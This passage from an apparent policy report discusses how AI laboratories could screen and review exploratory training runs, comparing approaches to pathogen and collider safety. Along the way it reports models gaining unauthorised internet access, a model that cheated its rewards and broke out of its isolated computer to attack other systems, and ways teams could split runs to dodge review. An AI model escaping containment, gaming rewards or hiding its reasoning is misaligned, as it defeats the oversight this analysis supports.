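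A budget doesn't solve the measurement problem, though. Aviation engineers have decades of accident records, but a new training method has no such history, so nobody can show that its risk is below 1 in 100,000. For catastrophes, a laboratory probably does better with a condition that people can debate. For example, it could require a full review, whatever the cost, when someone can describe a credible route from the run to mass casualties or a lasting loss of control, and existing safeguards don't cover that route. Staff will disagree about what is credible, but they can check a described route for mistakes, which they can't do with a bare probability.

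Ziosi and colleagues also mention robust decision making, a method from climate and disaster planning that compares options across many plausible futures. Suppose a new architecture might be no more efficient than the old one, three times as efficient, or thirty times as efficient. Training it on an isolated computer, with a required stop at an early checkpoint, is acceptable in all three cases, while training it with network access may be acceptable only in the first two. The laboratory can therefore choose the isolated computer without deciding how likely each case is. This approach remains largely untested for frontier AI.

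### The burden of false alarms

Suppose a laboratory receives 1,000 proposals in a year, of which 5 are hazardous. Its screen flags 80% of the hazardous proposals and 10% of the rest. About 104 proposals go to review, and only 4 of them are hazardous.

At $200,000 each, the reviews cost about $21 million. If every hazardous run would do $100 million of damage and a review prevents half of that damage, the laboratory avoids $200 million of losses. If only one hazardous run in ten would do that damage, it avoids $20 million, about what the reviews cost.

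A stricter screen might catch 60% of the hazardous proposals and wrongly flag 2% of the rest. The laboratory would hold about 23 reviews and find 3 hazardous runs. The looser screen would find one more hazardous run but require about 81 more reviews, which would cost $16 million.

False alarms also make reviewers less careful, because someone who sees 25 harmless proposals for every hazardous one will start to assume that the next is harmless. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an example involving reinforcement learning environments. In April 2026 the company froze changes to these environments for about a month, during which staff flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as cheatable rewards and broken tasks. In some cases human reviewers had dismissed automated flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer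 than they should have.

Automated screening can find much rarer problems, but it isn't necessarily quick. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search for cases in which Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised internet access during tests. The company flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review and found four incidents. One had happened in January but came to light only in August.

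The laboratory also needs to know how often its screen misses hazardous proposals, and five such proposals a year are too few to estimate this. It could write some hazardous proposals of its own, disguise them as ordinary ones and count how many get through. If the screen missed 4 of 20, the best estimate of its miss rate would be 20%, although the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%.

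### Any warning or all warnings

Triggers, capability forecasts and expert estimates can give conflicting results for the same proposal, so the laboratory needs a rule for combining them. Suppose each one misses 40% of hazardous proposals and falsely flags 10% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. If the laboratory reviews every proposal with at least one warning, it will miss 6.4% of hazardous proposals (0.4³) and falsely flag 27% of harmless ones (1 − 0.9³).

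| Rule for flagging a proposal | Hazardous proposals missed | Harmless proposals flagged | Proposals flagged out of 1,000 | Hazardous ones found out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One signal used alone | 40% | 10% | 103 | 3.0 |
| Any of the three | 6.4% | 27% | 274 | 4.7 |
| At least two of the three | 35% | 2.8% | 31 | 3.2 |
| All three | 78% | 0.1% | 2 | 1.1 |

Requiring all three warnings produces almost no false alarms, but it lets through nearly four in five hazardous runs. Requiring two warnings catches more hazardous runs than relying on one signal alone and produces far fewer false alarms. Accepting any warning catches the most hazardous runs but flags more than a quarter of all proposals, so it makes sense only if the next step takes little effort.

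### When every signal fails at once

Errors are least likely to be independent when a method is new. Suppose a hasty pilot understates what a new architecture can do. Staff use the pilot to estimate the run's effective compute, so their estimate is too low to trigger a review. Forecasters extrapolate from the same pilot and predict a low score. The experts read the pilot results and the forecast before they write down their own estimates. The laboratory then has three reassuring signals that all depend on the same flawed pilot.

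Suppose that in 20% of hazardous runs the method is so unfamiliar that all three signals miss the hazard. In the other 80%, each signal misses 25% of the time, independently of the others. Each signal still misses 40% overall (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25), so its record looks the same as before. But all three now miss together 21% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25³), more than three times the 6.4% expected if the signals were fully independent. For truly exploratory runs, the share with methods too unfamiliar for any signal to catch may well be higher than 20%.

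Signals can also disappear as models improve. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests by February 2026. That left the company relying mainly on the 16-person staff survey that METR criticised. A laboratory in that position may believe it has both test results and expert opinion when it has only expert opinion.

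At least one warning should therefore not depend on a prediction. Anyone can check the configuration to see whether a plan includes internet access or lets agents edit their own tools, and a wrong forecast doesn't change the answer. A "yes" to any screening question about an experiment's design should be enough for a closer look, even if the compute figures, the forecast and the experts' opinions are all reassuring.

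### A procedure in three stages

A laboratory can accept any warning at first and still hold few full reviews if it puts a cheap step in between.

| Stage | Which proposals | What happens | Illustrative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short form | All | The team answers the screening questions, gives its forecast and describes the worst plausible outcome | $100 |
| Quick look | Those with any warning | A specialist from outside the team reads the plan and questions its designers for up to half a day | $2,000 |
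| Full review | Those that pass the cost rule's bar or have a credible route to catastrophe, and those the specialist cannot judge | Several specialists examine the plan, repeat pilots where needed and propose precautions | $200,000 |

With 1,000 proposals and the "any warning" rule, a specialist would take a quick look at about 274. Suppose the specialist sends 90% of the hazardous ones to full review and clears 90% of the harmless ones. About 31 proposals would then get a full review, including 4.2 of the 5 hazardous ones. This would cost about $6.9 million, a third as much as the single screen, and would catch slightly more hazardous proposals. These figures assume that the specialist doesn't repeat the earlier mistakes, so the specialist should read the plan before seeing the team's forecast.

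The form doesn't have to create a new queue. An Anthropic researcher says in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* that experiments at the company are already subject to a cost-benefit question about how useful the answer will be for improving Claude, before they reach the people who decide on big training runs. The team could answer the safety questions at the same time.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are well behind the leaders, also starts with inexpensive checks. The developer runs benchmarks of general ability and of skills related to weapons, hacking and AI research, and confirms that it has not specially trained the model on chemical or biological data. If the model reaches any of the limits, the developer begins much more thorough testing. The developer must then also write a safety case before scaling up a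 leading model, and an outside organisation must approve the safety case.

Screening by benchmark scores works well for a developer whose models are mostly weak. At a leading laboratory, nearly every experiment starts from a model that would exceed the early limits, so those limits would not help choose which proposals to review. Benchmarks also require a finished model, which doesn't exist before an exploratory run starts, so the quick screening step has to examine the plan.

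Campos and colleagues, writing for the risk-management organisation SaferAI, want developers to do most of their risk work before the final training run, because strong security and containment take a long time to build and because people who do the work early face less pressure from a release date. The developer can settle beforehand which harms it will accept, which test scores require which precautions, and which scores the model is likely to reach. During training, it then only has to take the measurements and run an open-ended search for unexpected dangers.

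Campos and colleagues include "preliminary experiments" in their planning phase, so many exploratory runs would take place while the developer was still preparing its precautions. They also rely on scaling laws to predict which limits a model will cross, and those predictions are less reliable when the method is new. Their case for early preparation still applies, because one set of isolated computers and agreed responses can serve hundreds of experiments. If this cut the cost of a full review, including delay, from $200,000 to $50,000, the probability of a $100 million loss needed to justify a review would fall from 0.4% to 0.1%, and the laboratory could afford to review less obvious cases.

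### Three invented proposals

The estimates in the table are what a specialist might write down after a quick look. They are invented, like the proposals.

| Proposal | p | L | e | p × L × e | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small model that reasons without words | 0.2% | $20 million | 0.25 | $10,000 | Goes ahead at this size |
| Self-play on the best coding model | 0.77% | $100 million | 0.5 | $385,000 | Full review |
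| Thirty agents with internet access | 5% | $10 million | 0.8 | $400,000 | Full review, unless the team gives up live access |

The first team wants to train a model with 2 billion weights that works through problems internally and writes down only the answer. The run is far below any compute limit, and neither the forecast nor the experts' opinions give reason for concern. The run gets a quick look only because people can't read the model's reasoning. The specialist finds that the model will have no tools and no network connection. Even if the design proved ten times as efficient as expected, the model would be much weaker than those the laboratory already sells.

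A full review would be hard to justify for a run this small. The larger danger is that the experiment succeeds and the laboratory adopts the design for its biggest models before anyone has found another way to monitor them. The approval should therefore cover only this run. If the team wants to use more than four times the computation or give the model tools, it has to submit a new form.

The self-play proposal is harder to decide on. The forecast gives a 12% chance that the model will cross the alert level for hacking, and the panel's mean estimate is 7.7%. If a model that crosses the level has a 5% chance of doing $100 million of damage, p is 0.6% by the forecast, which is above the bar, and 0.39% by the panel's estimate, which is below it.

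The specialist then asks whether 5% is right for this kind of training. It might suit a model that only became good at hacking, but a self-play run could also reward cheating. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its sealed-off computer and attack other systems to succeed at its task. None of the ordinary models misbehaved as badly in the same simulations. This is a good reason to raise the 5%, but not a basis for choosing an exact percentage, because the experiment concentrated flaws that normal training would dilute. At 10%, even the panel's figure gives a p of 0.77%, and the proposal goes to full review.

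The third proposal is the week-long experiment with thirty copies of the model and a shared notebook, this time with open internet access. It does not set off the usual compute or loss triggers. The capability forecast shows no change from last week, and experts who use the model every day are not worried. The proposal gets a quick look only because the team has to report the internet access and the shared notebook on the form.

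The expected benefit of a review is well above its cost, mainly because reviewers can reduce the risk from network access. But the team may not need the live internet. If saved copies of the relevant websites are enough, setting them up might cost $10,000 and remove most of the danger to outsiders. The specialist could then approve the experiment after checking that the computers really are isolated. That check matters because in Anthropic's four incidents, the models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

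### Ways round a review

Any fixed limit gives teams a reason to stay just below it. Under a limit of 1,000 agent-hours, for instance, a team could split the week-long experiment with thirty copies into six experiments with five copies each, and each would use only 840 agent-hours. If all six groups read the same notebook, they are effectively running the original experiment without a review.

Splitting a training run works the same way, with each part starting from the previous part's final checkpoint. The laboratory can prevent this by adding up all the work that starts from the same weights or shares notes, data or code over a period such as 90 days. METR's template has a similar safeguard, requiring a full evaluation when a model has at least four times the effective compute of the last model that received one. Three successive increases of 1.6x would therefore trigger an evaluation (1.6³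 = 4.1), though none would alone. The template also requires an evaluation at least every six months, so a team that stopped at 3.9x could not postpone one indefinitely.

A team can also bypass rules that cover training by calling an experiment an evaluation or a debugging session, even without intending to deceive anyone. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic greatly strengthened its controls on training and internal agents but overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. The four incidents occurred in evaluations. A rule that covers any system able to run code or reach a network makes this kind of gap less likely.

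Estimates are easier to adjust than names. A researcher who knows the bar is 0.4% may find reasons to write 0.3%. The laboratory should keep every version of a form so reviewers can see when a team has lowered its estimate after an earlier version failed. If many teams' estimates cluster just below the bar, someone should look at those proposals again.

A form filled out honestly can also be wrong. Anthropic found that errors in the software setup had caused some of its runs to train on a model's written reasoning. Those teams would have said beforehand that they weren't doing this. Software should therefore compare the form with the run's actual configuration when the run starts and again after any change.

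### Experiments proposed by AI

These stages assume that people write the proposals, but that is changing quickly. 杨 reports in the Chinese news article *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现* that in August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were working on research and engineering at Anthropic at the same time, and that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, while people gave high-level instructions and supervised.

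Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes one such project, in which AI agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and the scoring method, and the agents designed every experiment. In 800 hours of combined work, the agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best possible ones. Two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The computation cost roughly $18,000, so a single $200,000 review would have cost about eleven times as much.

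Reviewing such experiments one at a time quickly becomes impossible. If 30,000 agents each proposed one experiment a day, the "any warning" rule would send about 57,000 proposals a week for a quick look. If each look took half a day, the laboratory would need about 5,700 specialists.

Applying the rule to each such experiment separately also gives the wrong answer. Suppose an experiment has a one in a million chance of causing a $100 million loss. A review that averted half of the expected loss would be worth $50. But a programme of 10,000 such experiments has about a 1% chance of causing such a loss, and a review of the whole programme would be worth about $500,000, well above its cost.

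The laboratory should therefore review research programmes and set limits that software can enforce. A reviewer might allow agents to run any experiments for a month, provided they start from one named model, stay within a total compute limit, have no outside network access and cannot edit the grader. An experiment outside those limits would need a form and, if it raised a warning, a brief check. IFP, an American think tank, proposes a similar approach for public policy, in which officials would name the automated research activities likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each.

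AI can also help sort the proposals that fall outside the limits. Anthropic already sorts the records of its agents' work this way. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and that about 50 with the highest priority go to people. Only about one flagged transcript in 2,000 reaches a person, so whether anyone sees a problem in a flagged transcript depends almost entirely on the ranking. A model that ranks proposals written by copies of itself may miss the same hazards they missed, so the laboratory should use a different model, test it with planted hazards and have people read a random sample of the proposals it ranks lowest.

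## Who conducts the review and what it can require

When a specialist sends a proposal to full review, the research team must describe its plan in more detail than the short form allows. Belfield's list of what a company could share before a large run is a good starting point. It includes the run's dates, computation, data and expected abilities. It also covers how the company will watch for surprises during training, how it will protect the weights, and who will test the model, with what resources and for how long.

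For an exploratory run, the team should also state what its forecast is based on and describe the least dangerous experiment that would answer the same question. In the case of the thirty agents, saved copies of websites were a safer substitute for the live internet.

The reviewers then consider how the run could turn out. For the self-play run on the coding model, they would ask what happens if the model becomes much better at hacking than forecast, or if it learns to cheat its scoring software and then cheats in other work too. They should also plan for what happens if the method works, because other teams may copy it on larger models within weeks, perhaps with fewer precautions.

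The team has to produce a safety case, which explains why each bad outcome is unlikely or why the precautions would contain it. Safety cases are normally used to judge whether a system is safe enough to deploy, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Before a run there is no system to test, so much of the evidence has to be about the setup around it, such as the isolated computers and the monitoring.

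OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 add a step that would help with new methods. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes how someone other than the safety case's author looks for flaws in the case, estimates the risk separately, and writes up both in a "dissent report". The training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. 卜 says the rule covers starting a frontier reinforcement learning run, but OpenAI's own text mentions only "continuing" one.

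The veto protects against a single overconfident executive, but less well against a mistake in the safety case, because all the executives read the same document. Whoever writes the dissent report should therefore study the plan and the pilot data before reading the team's argument.

Reviewers can approve the run, refuse it, approve it with conditions or ask for a smaller run first. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller ones to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

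### Conditions for going ahead

Most useful reviews will probably end in approval with conditions.

| Condition | What it guards against | What the reviewers should check |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation from live networks | Harm to outsiders, and copying of the weights over the internet | Whether someone has tried to get out of the isolated computers and failed |
| Limits on tools and permissions | Agents that edit their own tests or use staff accounts | What the software actually allows, not just what the plan describes |
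| Protection of the weights | Theft by hackers or staff | Who can copy each checkpoint, including early ones without safeguards |
| Tests at named checkpoints | Abilities or habits that appear partway through | When each test happens and which results count as bad |
| A stopping rule | A team that explains away a bad result | Whether the run pauses automatically |
| A named person able to halt the run | Delay while staff look for someone with authority | Whether that person or a deputy is always reachable |

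For the self-play run, reviewers might ask for the hacking test to be run a tenth, a quarter and half of the way through training. The run would pause if a score reached 50%, ten percentage points below the alert level, or if the model contacted anything outside its isolated computers. The person assigned to halt the run should not need permission to do so and should not be penalized for a false alarm.

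OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats containment as the main precaution during research, with testing and close monitoring taking that role during internal use. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that training is done without an internet connection and that work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. It also reports that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

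Deciding to give that order can take much longer. OpenAI's monitoring system aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. Help Net Security reports that if the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and should pause the activity if they can't. Thirty agents could do 30 agent-hours of work in that hour. A fast stop is therefore a poor substitute for isolation, although OpenAI found that its stricter security caused significant costs and delays to its research.

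Reviewers can also ask the team to log every change it makes during the run and what prompted it. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) explains why with the example of engineers who see alarming statements in a model's reasoning and add training examples with nicer-sounding reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but if they do it often enough, it becomes hard to distinguish from training the model to hide its thoughts, and nobody could tell from the finished model that this had happened.

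### Changes that reopen the decision

Reviewers approve a particular plan, so they should list the changes or results that would cancel the approval. For the self-play run, these could include a different starting model, a new reward, more tools, or a result far outside the forecast.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a similar list for models already in use. It recommends retesting after significant changes such as new tools, longer inputs or training for a special field. The list also includes outside developments, because a new agent scaffold published elsewhere can make an old model more capable. Similarly, a technique published during a long exploratory run could undermine a forecast made before the run started.

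A fault found in one run may affect others. OpenAI's guidelines call for a plan to pause all the relevant runs at once if staff discover something that could invalidate a safety case, such as a new security flaw. This works only if the laboratory records which approvals rely on which safeguards. If twelve approvals assume that the same isolation software works, and a model escapes it during one run, the laboratory should reconsider all twelve.

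### Choosing the reviewer

Current policies leave most final decisions to the head of the company, but someone else can examine the plan first.

| Reviewer | Main strength | Main weakness | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The research team | Knows the method in detail | Wants the run to go ahead | Writing the proposal, and small variations within agreed limits |
| An internal safety group | Has access to company records and can answer within days | Depends on the company's executives | Most quick looks and full reviews |
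| The board | Can overrule executives | Meets rarely and lacks technical detail | Setting the acceptable level of risk and settling serious disputes |
| Embedded outside evaluators | Can question the company's assumptions and publish findings | Depend on the company for access | Checking the internal group's work, and the most serious proposals |
| A regulator | Can bind every company | Is slow and short of specialists | The few largest runs, and inspecting companies' review systems |

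An internal safety group should conduct most reviews, because proposals arrive every week and reviewers must always be available. Its members should not report to the manager whose run they are reviewing. The Frontier Model Forum notes that internal teams know their systems deeply, while outsiders can bring independent methods and notice things that insiders miss. It concludes that outside assessment should supplement internal processes, not replace them. The Forum represents AI developers, who have an interest in keeping control of reviews, but its division of labour is sensible for small experiments.

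A board can help most by deciding in advance what risk the company will accept. It would add little by reading training plans, but it can hear an appeal when the head of safety objects to a run and the chief executive wants to proceed.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed that every leading AI company host them and committed Anthropic to doing so. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. The essay compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

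A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started receiving this access. The company was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

The case for giving outside evaluators access to a model before release is strong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for scheming (secretly pursuing goals their developers did not intend), worries that signs of it might appear partway through training and then disappear from view. It also argues that outside evaluators can make safety claims more credible,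 because a company can't publish the private data behind a claim that its training was safe, but an outsider can inspect the data and publish a conclusion.

Apollo does this work itself, so it would gain if companies adopted the idea. It acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to test properly for scheming, even with perfect access. It suggests starting with old training runs, or with only the data used between two checkpoints that behave very differently.

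OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months, examining questions such as whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and set its own priorities within the limits of the agreed access.

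OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

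Embedded evaluators mostly study models and training that already exist, so they are not yet reviewing runs in advance. Apollo Research expects its assessments to cause no delay because they can take place while training continues, but this means the run has started before the evaluators reach a view. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work may achieve little if the findings have little influence on development decisions. A laboratory could fix this by letting embedded evaluators see high-risk plans before launch and requiring a written answer to any objection.

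Secrecy will be hardest to manage for exploratory runs. Apollo distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from those that someone can pass on in a few sentences, such as a new architecture. A company can protect bulk data by letting outsiders analyse it only on company computers. But outsiders can't forget a new method once they understand it, so the company has to rely on confidentiality agreements. Exploratory runs often depend on this second kind of secret, so companies will be most reluctant to show outsiders the plans that most need their review.

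### The case for government approval

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how government approval could develop. Companies would first notify the government of their largest planned runs. Later they would submit a risk assessment, possibly a safety case, for independent experts to check. Eventually, particular runs might need a regulator's approval, as certain high-risk biological experiments and rocket launches already do. A run would not go ahead unless the regulator was satisfied that the risks were low enough. The government could enforce this by limiting access to advanced chips.

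The strongest reason for such a system is that people outside the company would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe, yet have no say in the decision. A common rule would also help a careful company, which now has to worry that its rivals will continue while it waits. METR's *AI action plan comment*, written for the US government in 2025, recommended preparing for outside oversight of companies' plans above a certain scale, in case circumstances warranted it.

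Delay is a weaker objection to reviewing large runs than small ones. Belfield expected that only a few companies would be able to do frontier runs, and that each would do one or two a year. A month's wait might be tolerable for a run that takes months to plan, but it would be unreasonable for a two-day experiment. A laboratory may start hundreds of these small experiments in the time a regulator takes to review one.

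In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the pace of political institutions to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a whole day to greet another tree. If a regulator took two years to update its list of dangerous methods, the list would describe the experiments of two years earlier.

To address the secrecy objection, Belfield proposes that companies give sensitive details only to the government and publish a shorter account. That would keep the details from competitors, but a government office holding every company's unpublished methods would be an obvious target for foreign spies.

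The shortage of expertise is harder to solve. METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people about eleven weeks. At that pace, a regulator with 20 equally skilled specialists could complete about 38 assessments a year. That might cover the largest runs at several companies, but not thousands of experiments. Many of the people who could judge a new training method work for the companies the regulator would oversee.

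Pre-approval therefore makes most sense for a small number of very large runs. Even for those, the regulator would need a better test than size. Belfield assumed that progress would continue to depend heavily on computing power, and acknowledged that his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms reduced that dependence. For exploratory runs, a regulator could approve a company's review procedure, inspect a random sample of its decisions and punish the company for hiding proposals.

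### Federal review of pathogen research

The United States has divided the review of genetic engineering experiments in a similar way since the 1970s. Committees at universities and other institutions review most experiments, and federal officials handle a small number of special cases.

In 2017, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) set up a review for research proposals that were "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. Broadly, this meant a pathogen that scientists had made more transmissible or more virulent, and that could probably spread widely and cause serious disease in humans. The agency considering a grant had to identify such proposals and refer them to a committee drawn from several fields. One of the committee's criteria was that no equally effective but safer method could answer the scientific question.

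The definition depends on an experiment's expected results, not the scientists' intentions. A team trying to develop a vaccine could fall under the rule if its experiment was likely to produce a dangerous virus along the way. An AI rule could likewise cover any run that is reasonably anticipated to cross an alert level, whatever its purpose.

HHS reviewed only three projects in roughly the first five years. Few scientists may have proposed such work, or funding agencies may have failed to recognise it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the framework in January 2023 because it gave no standard for deciding what was "reasonably anticipated".

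A White House policy published in May 2024 counted a result if relevant experts would expect it with a non-trivial likelihood, even without high confidence, but not if it was technically possible but highly unlikely. This definition is clearer, but it still excludes the surprises that matter most in exploratory work.

The new policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. The order also restricted federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which it defined partly as work that could have significant consequences for society and that would "seek or achieve" certain harmful results. *Nature* reported that summer that the National Institutes of Health had suspended dozens of pathogen studies. The September 2025 deadline passed without a replacement policy.

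The change of wording matters for anyone writing a similar rule for AI. Before an experiment, reviewers can ask what its designers seek but can't know what it will achieve. "Reasonably anticipated" at least makes them consider unintended results in advance. Both versions relied mainly on federal funding, which gives the government little power over private AI laboratories.

### Physicists and the end of the world

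Physicists faced an extreme version of this decision during the Second World War, when those planning the first nuclear weapons worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere by making nitrogen nuclei fuse. In *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), Konopinski, Marvin and Teller later compared the energy that the reactions would release with the energy that the hot gas would lose as radiation. Even with assumptions that favoured ignition, the losses were larger, so the reaction should die out.

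They still recommended more work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Physicists had done reassuring calculations before the first nuclear test, but the report containing the fuller argument is dated a year after it.

Particle colliders raised similar fears decades later. Critics suggested that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more of the same. The main reply was that cosmic rays cause similar or stronger collisions throughout the universe, yet the Moon and stars survive. One influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion for each year of operation.

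Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this analysis needed about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far higher than the risk the analysis reported. The safety argument did have a gap. People can live only on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom noticed this in 2005, when the collider had already been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower than the original, at under 1 in a trillion a year, but it wasn't available when the collider started.

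Ord and colleagues give a formula for this problem:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A)

X is the catastrophe, A means the safety argument is sound, and ¬A means it is not. P(X|A) is the figure in the safety report, which the table assumes is 1 in a billion. The rest of the formula adds the risk that remains if the argument is unsound.

| Chance that the argument fails | Risk of catastrophe if it does | Total risk |
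|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 1% | About 1 in 10,000 |

Even in the middle row, where the argument has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the total is about 10,000 times the reported figure. Lowering the report's estimate from 1 in a billion to below 10^−40 would barely change the totals in the table. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano described a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) as that unlikely, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017).

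Adding a second argument that doesn't depend on the first can make a safety analysis less likely to be wrong. The LHC's safety analysis argued that tiny black holes would evaporate, that any stable ones would be unable to lose their electric charge, and that dense stars would already have been destroyed if such black holes were dangerous. The analysis would be falsely reassuring only if all three arguments failed. Ord and colleagues still thought the LHC report should not settle the question. They recommended that one team try to assess the risk objectively while a second team of devil's advocates tries to show that the experiment is dangerous. The second team's role resembles that of OpenAI's dissent report.

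### Where the comparison with AI fails

Physicists could draw on tested theories and on natural collisions that resembled their experiment. AI researchers have no comparable evidence about a new training method, which may not follow the scaling laws of past models. Even predictions based on good theory can be wrong, as in the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. The designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium.

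The chance that a safety argument fails is therefore probably much higher than 1 in 1,000 for an exploratory AI run. If the argument has ten steps and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is almost 10%. The risk estimates also start higher. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that claimed probabilities of disaster from AI are very far from tiny, and argues that when a choice is unavoidable, experts' rough judgements are all anyone has to work with.

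AI training runs are also far more numerous than large colliders, and much shorter. There are only a few large colliders and each operates for years, so physicists can spend years on one safety argument and correct it later. An AI laboratory may do 1,000 exploratory runs in a year, some lasting only days. If a flaw in the argument behind a standard approval took five years to find, thousands of runs might have relied on that argument by then.

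AI reviewers have an easier job than collider reviewers in one respect, because a laboratory can train a model on an isolated computer, start small and stop, while nobody can operate a collider where a planet-destroying particle would do no harm. Suppose the safety case for the self-play run puts the chance of serious harm at 1 in 10,000, but the case has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the chance of serious harm is 2% if it is. The total risk is then about 0.2%, twenty times the team's figure. If isolation prevented nine-tenths of the harm that would follow from a wrong forecast, the total would fall to about 0.03%, even if the forecast didn't improve.

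## How the policies have worked in practice

Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy in September 2023, so it has the longest record to check. In October 2024, the company reviewed its first year under the policy and reported four places where it had fallen short of its promises.

Anthropic (2026) says on its policy updates page that it finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month interval ended. Testers had replaced the tasks named in the policy's autonomy test without first amending the policy, which was ambiguous about whether they needed to. Some tests left out basic methods of eliciting capabilities, such as letting the model reason in writing or giving it several attempts and counting the best one. In one area, Anthropic had not designed its tests to show that the 6x safety buffer existed. Staff used rough predictions instead, because they had no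 method that could give a figure they were confident in.

A three-day delay is trivial, but a missing elicitation method can change a test result. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 30% of independent attempts. In ten attempts, it will succeed at least once 97% of the time. If the alert level is 60%, the model would score below it when allowed one attempt and above it when allowed ten. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models, and began tracking such gaps.

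The company also relaxed rules it had failed to meet. After it overran a three-month deadline by three days, it extended the limit to six months. It argued that rushing makes tests worse, and the three extra days had let the team improve its tests.

The policy had its clearest success in May 2025, when Anthropic applied a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3. The company could no longer make a good case that its models posed little risk of helping someone build a chemical or biological weapon, though it had no proof that the risk was high either. Holden Karnofsky, who advised on the policy inside the company, thinks it made a real difference. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he explains that blocking dangerous requests took work from many teams with other priorities, and that they cooperated because the company had publicly declared the goal.

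Even then, Anthropic changed its security standard in the same month that it began to apply. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but an amended footnote extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and everyone compromised by a state. Karnofsky thinks it was unrealistic to expect protection against skilled employees with authorised access in the time available. That may be true, but Delaney and colleagues worry most about theft by people with access.

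### A threshold that became hard to rule out

By February 2026, Anthropic was less sure about a different threshold, which covered models that could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher working remotely. Anthropic had promised that if a model crossed this threshold, the company would write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risk from models pursuing goals of their own.

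On February 10, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. It added that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". The company supplemented those assessments by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for any model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5.

Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold. Version 3.0 of the policy kept only a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one year. It also dropped the promise to make an affirmative case, although it recommends that the whole industry make a similar argument.

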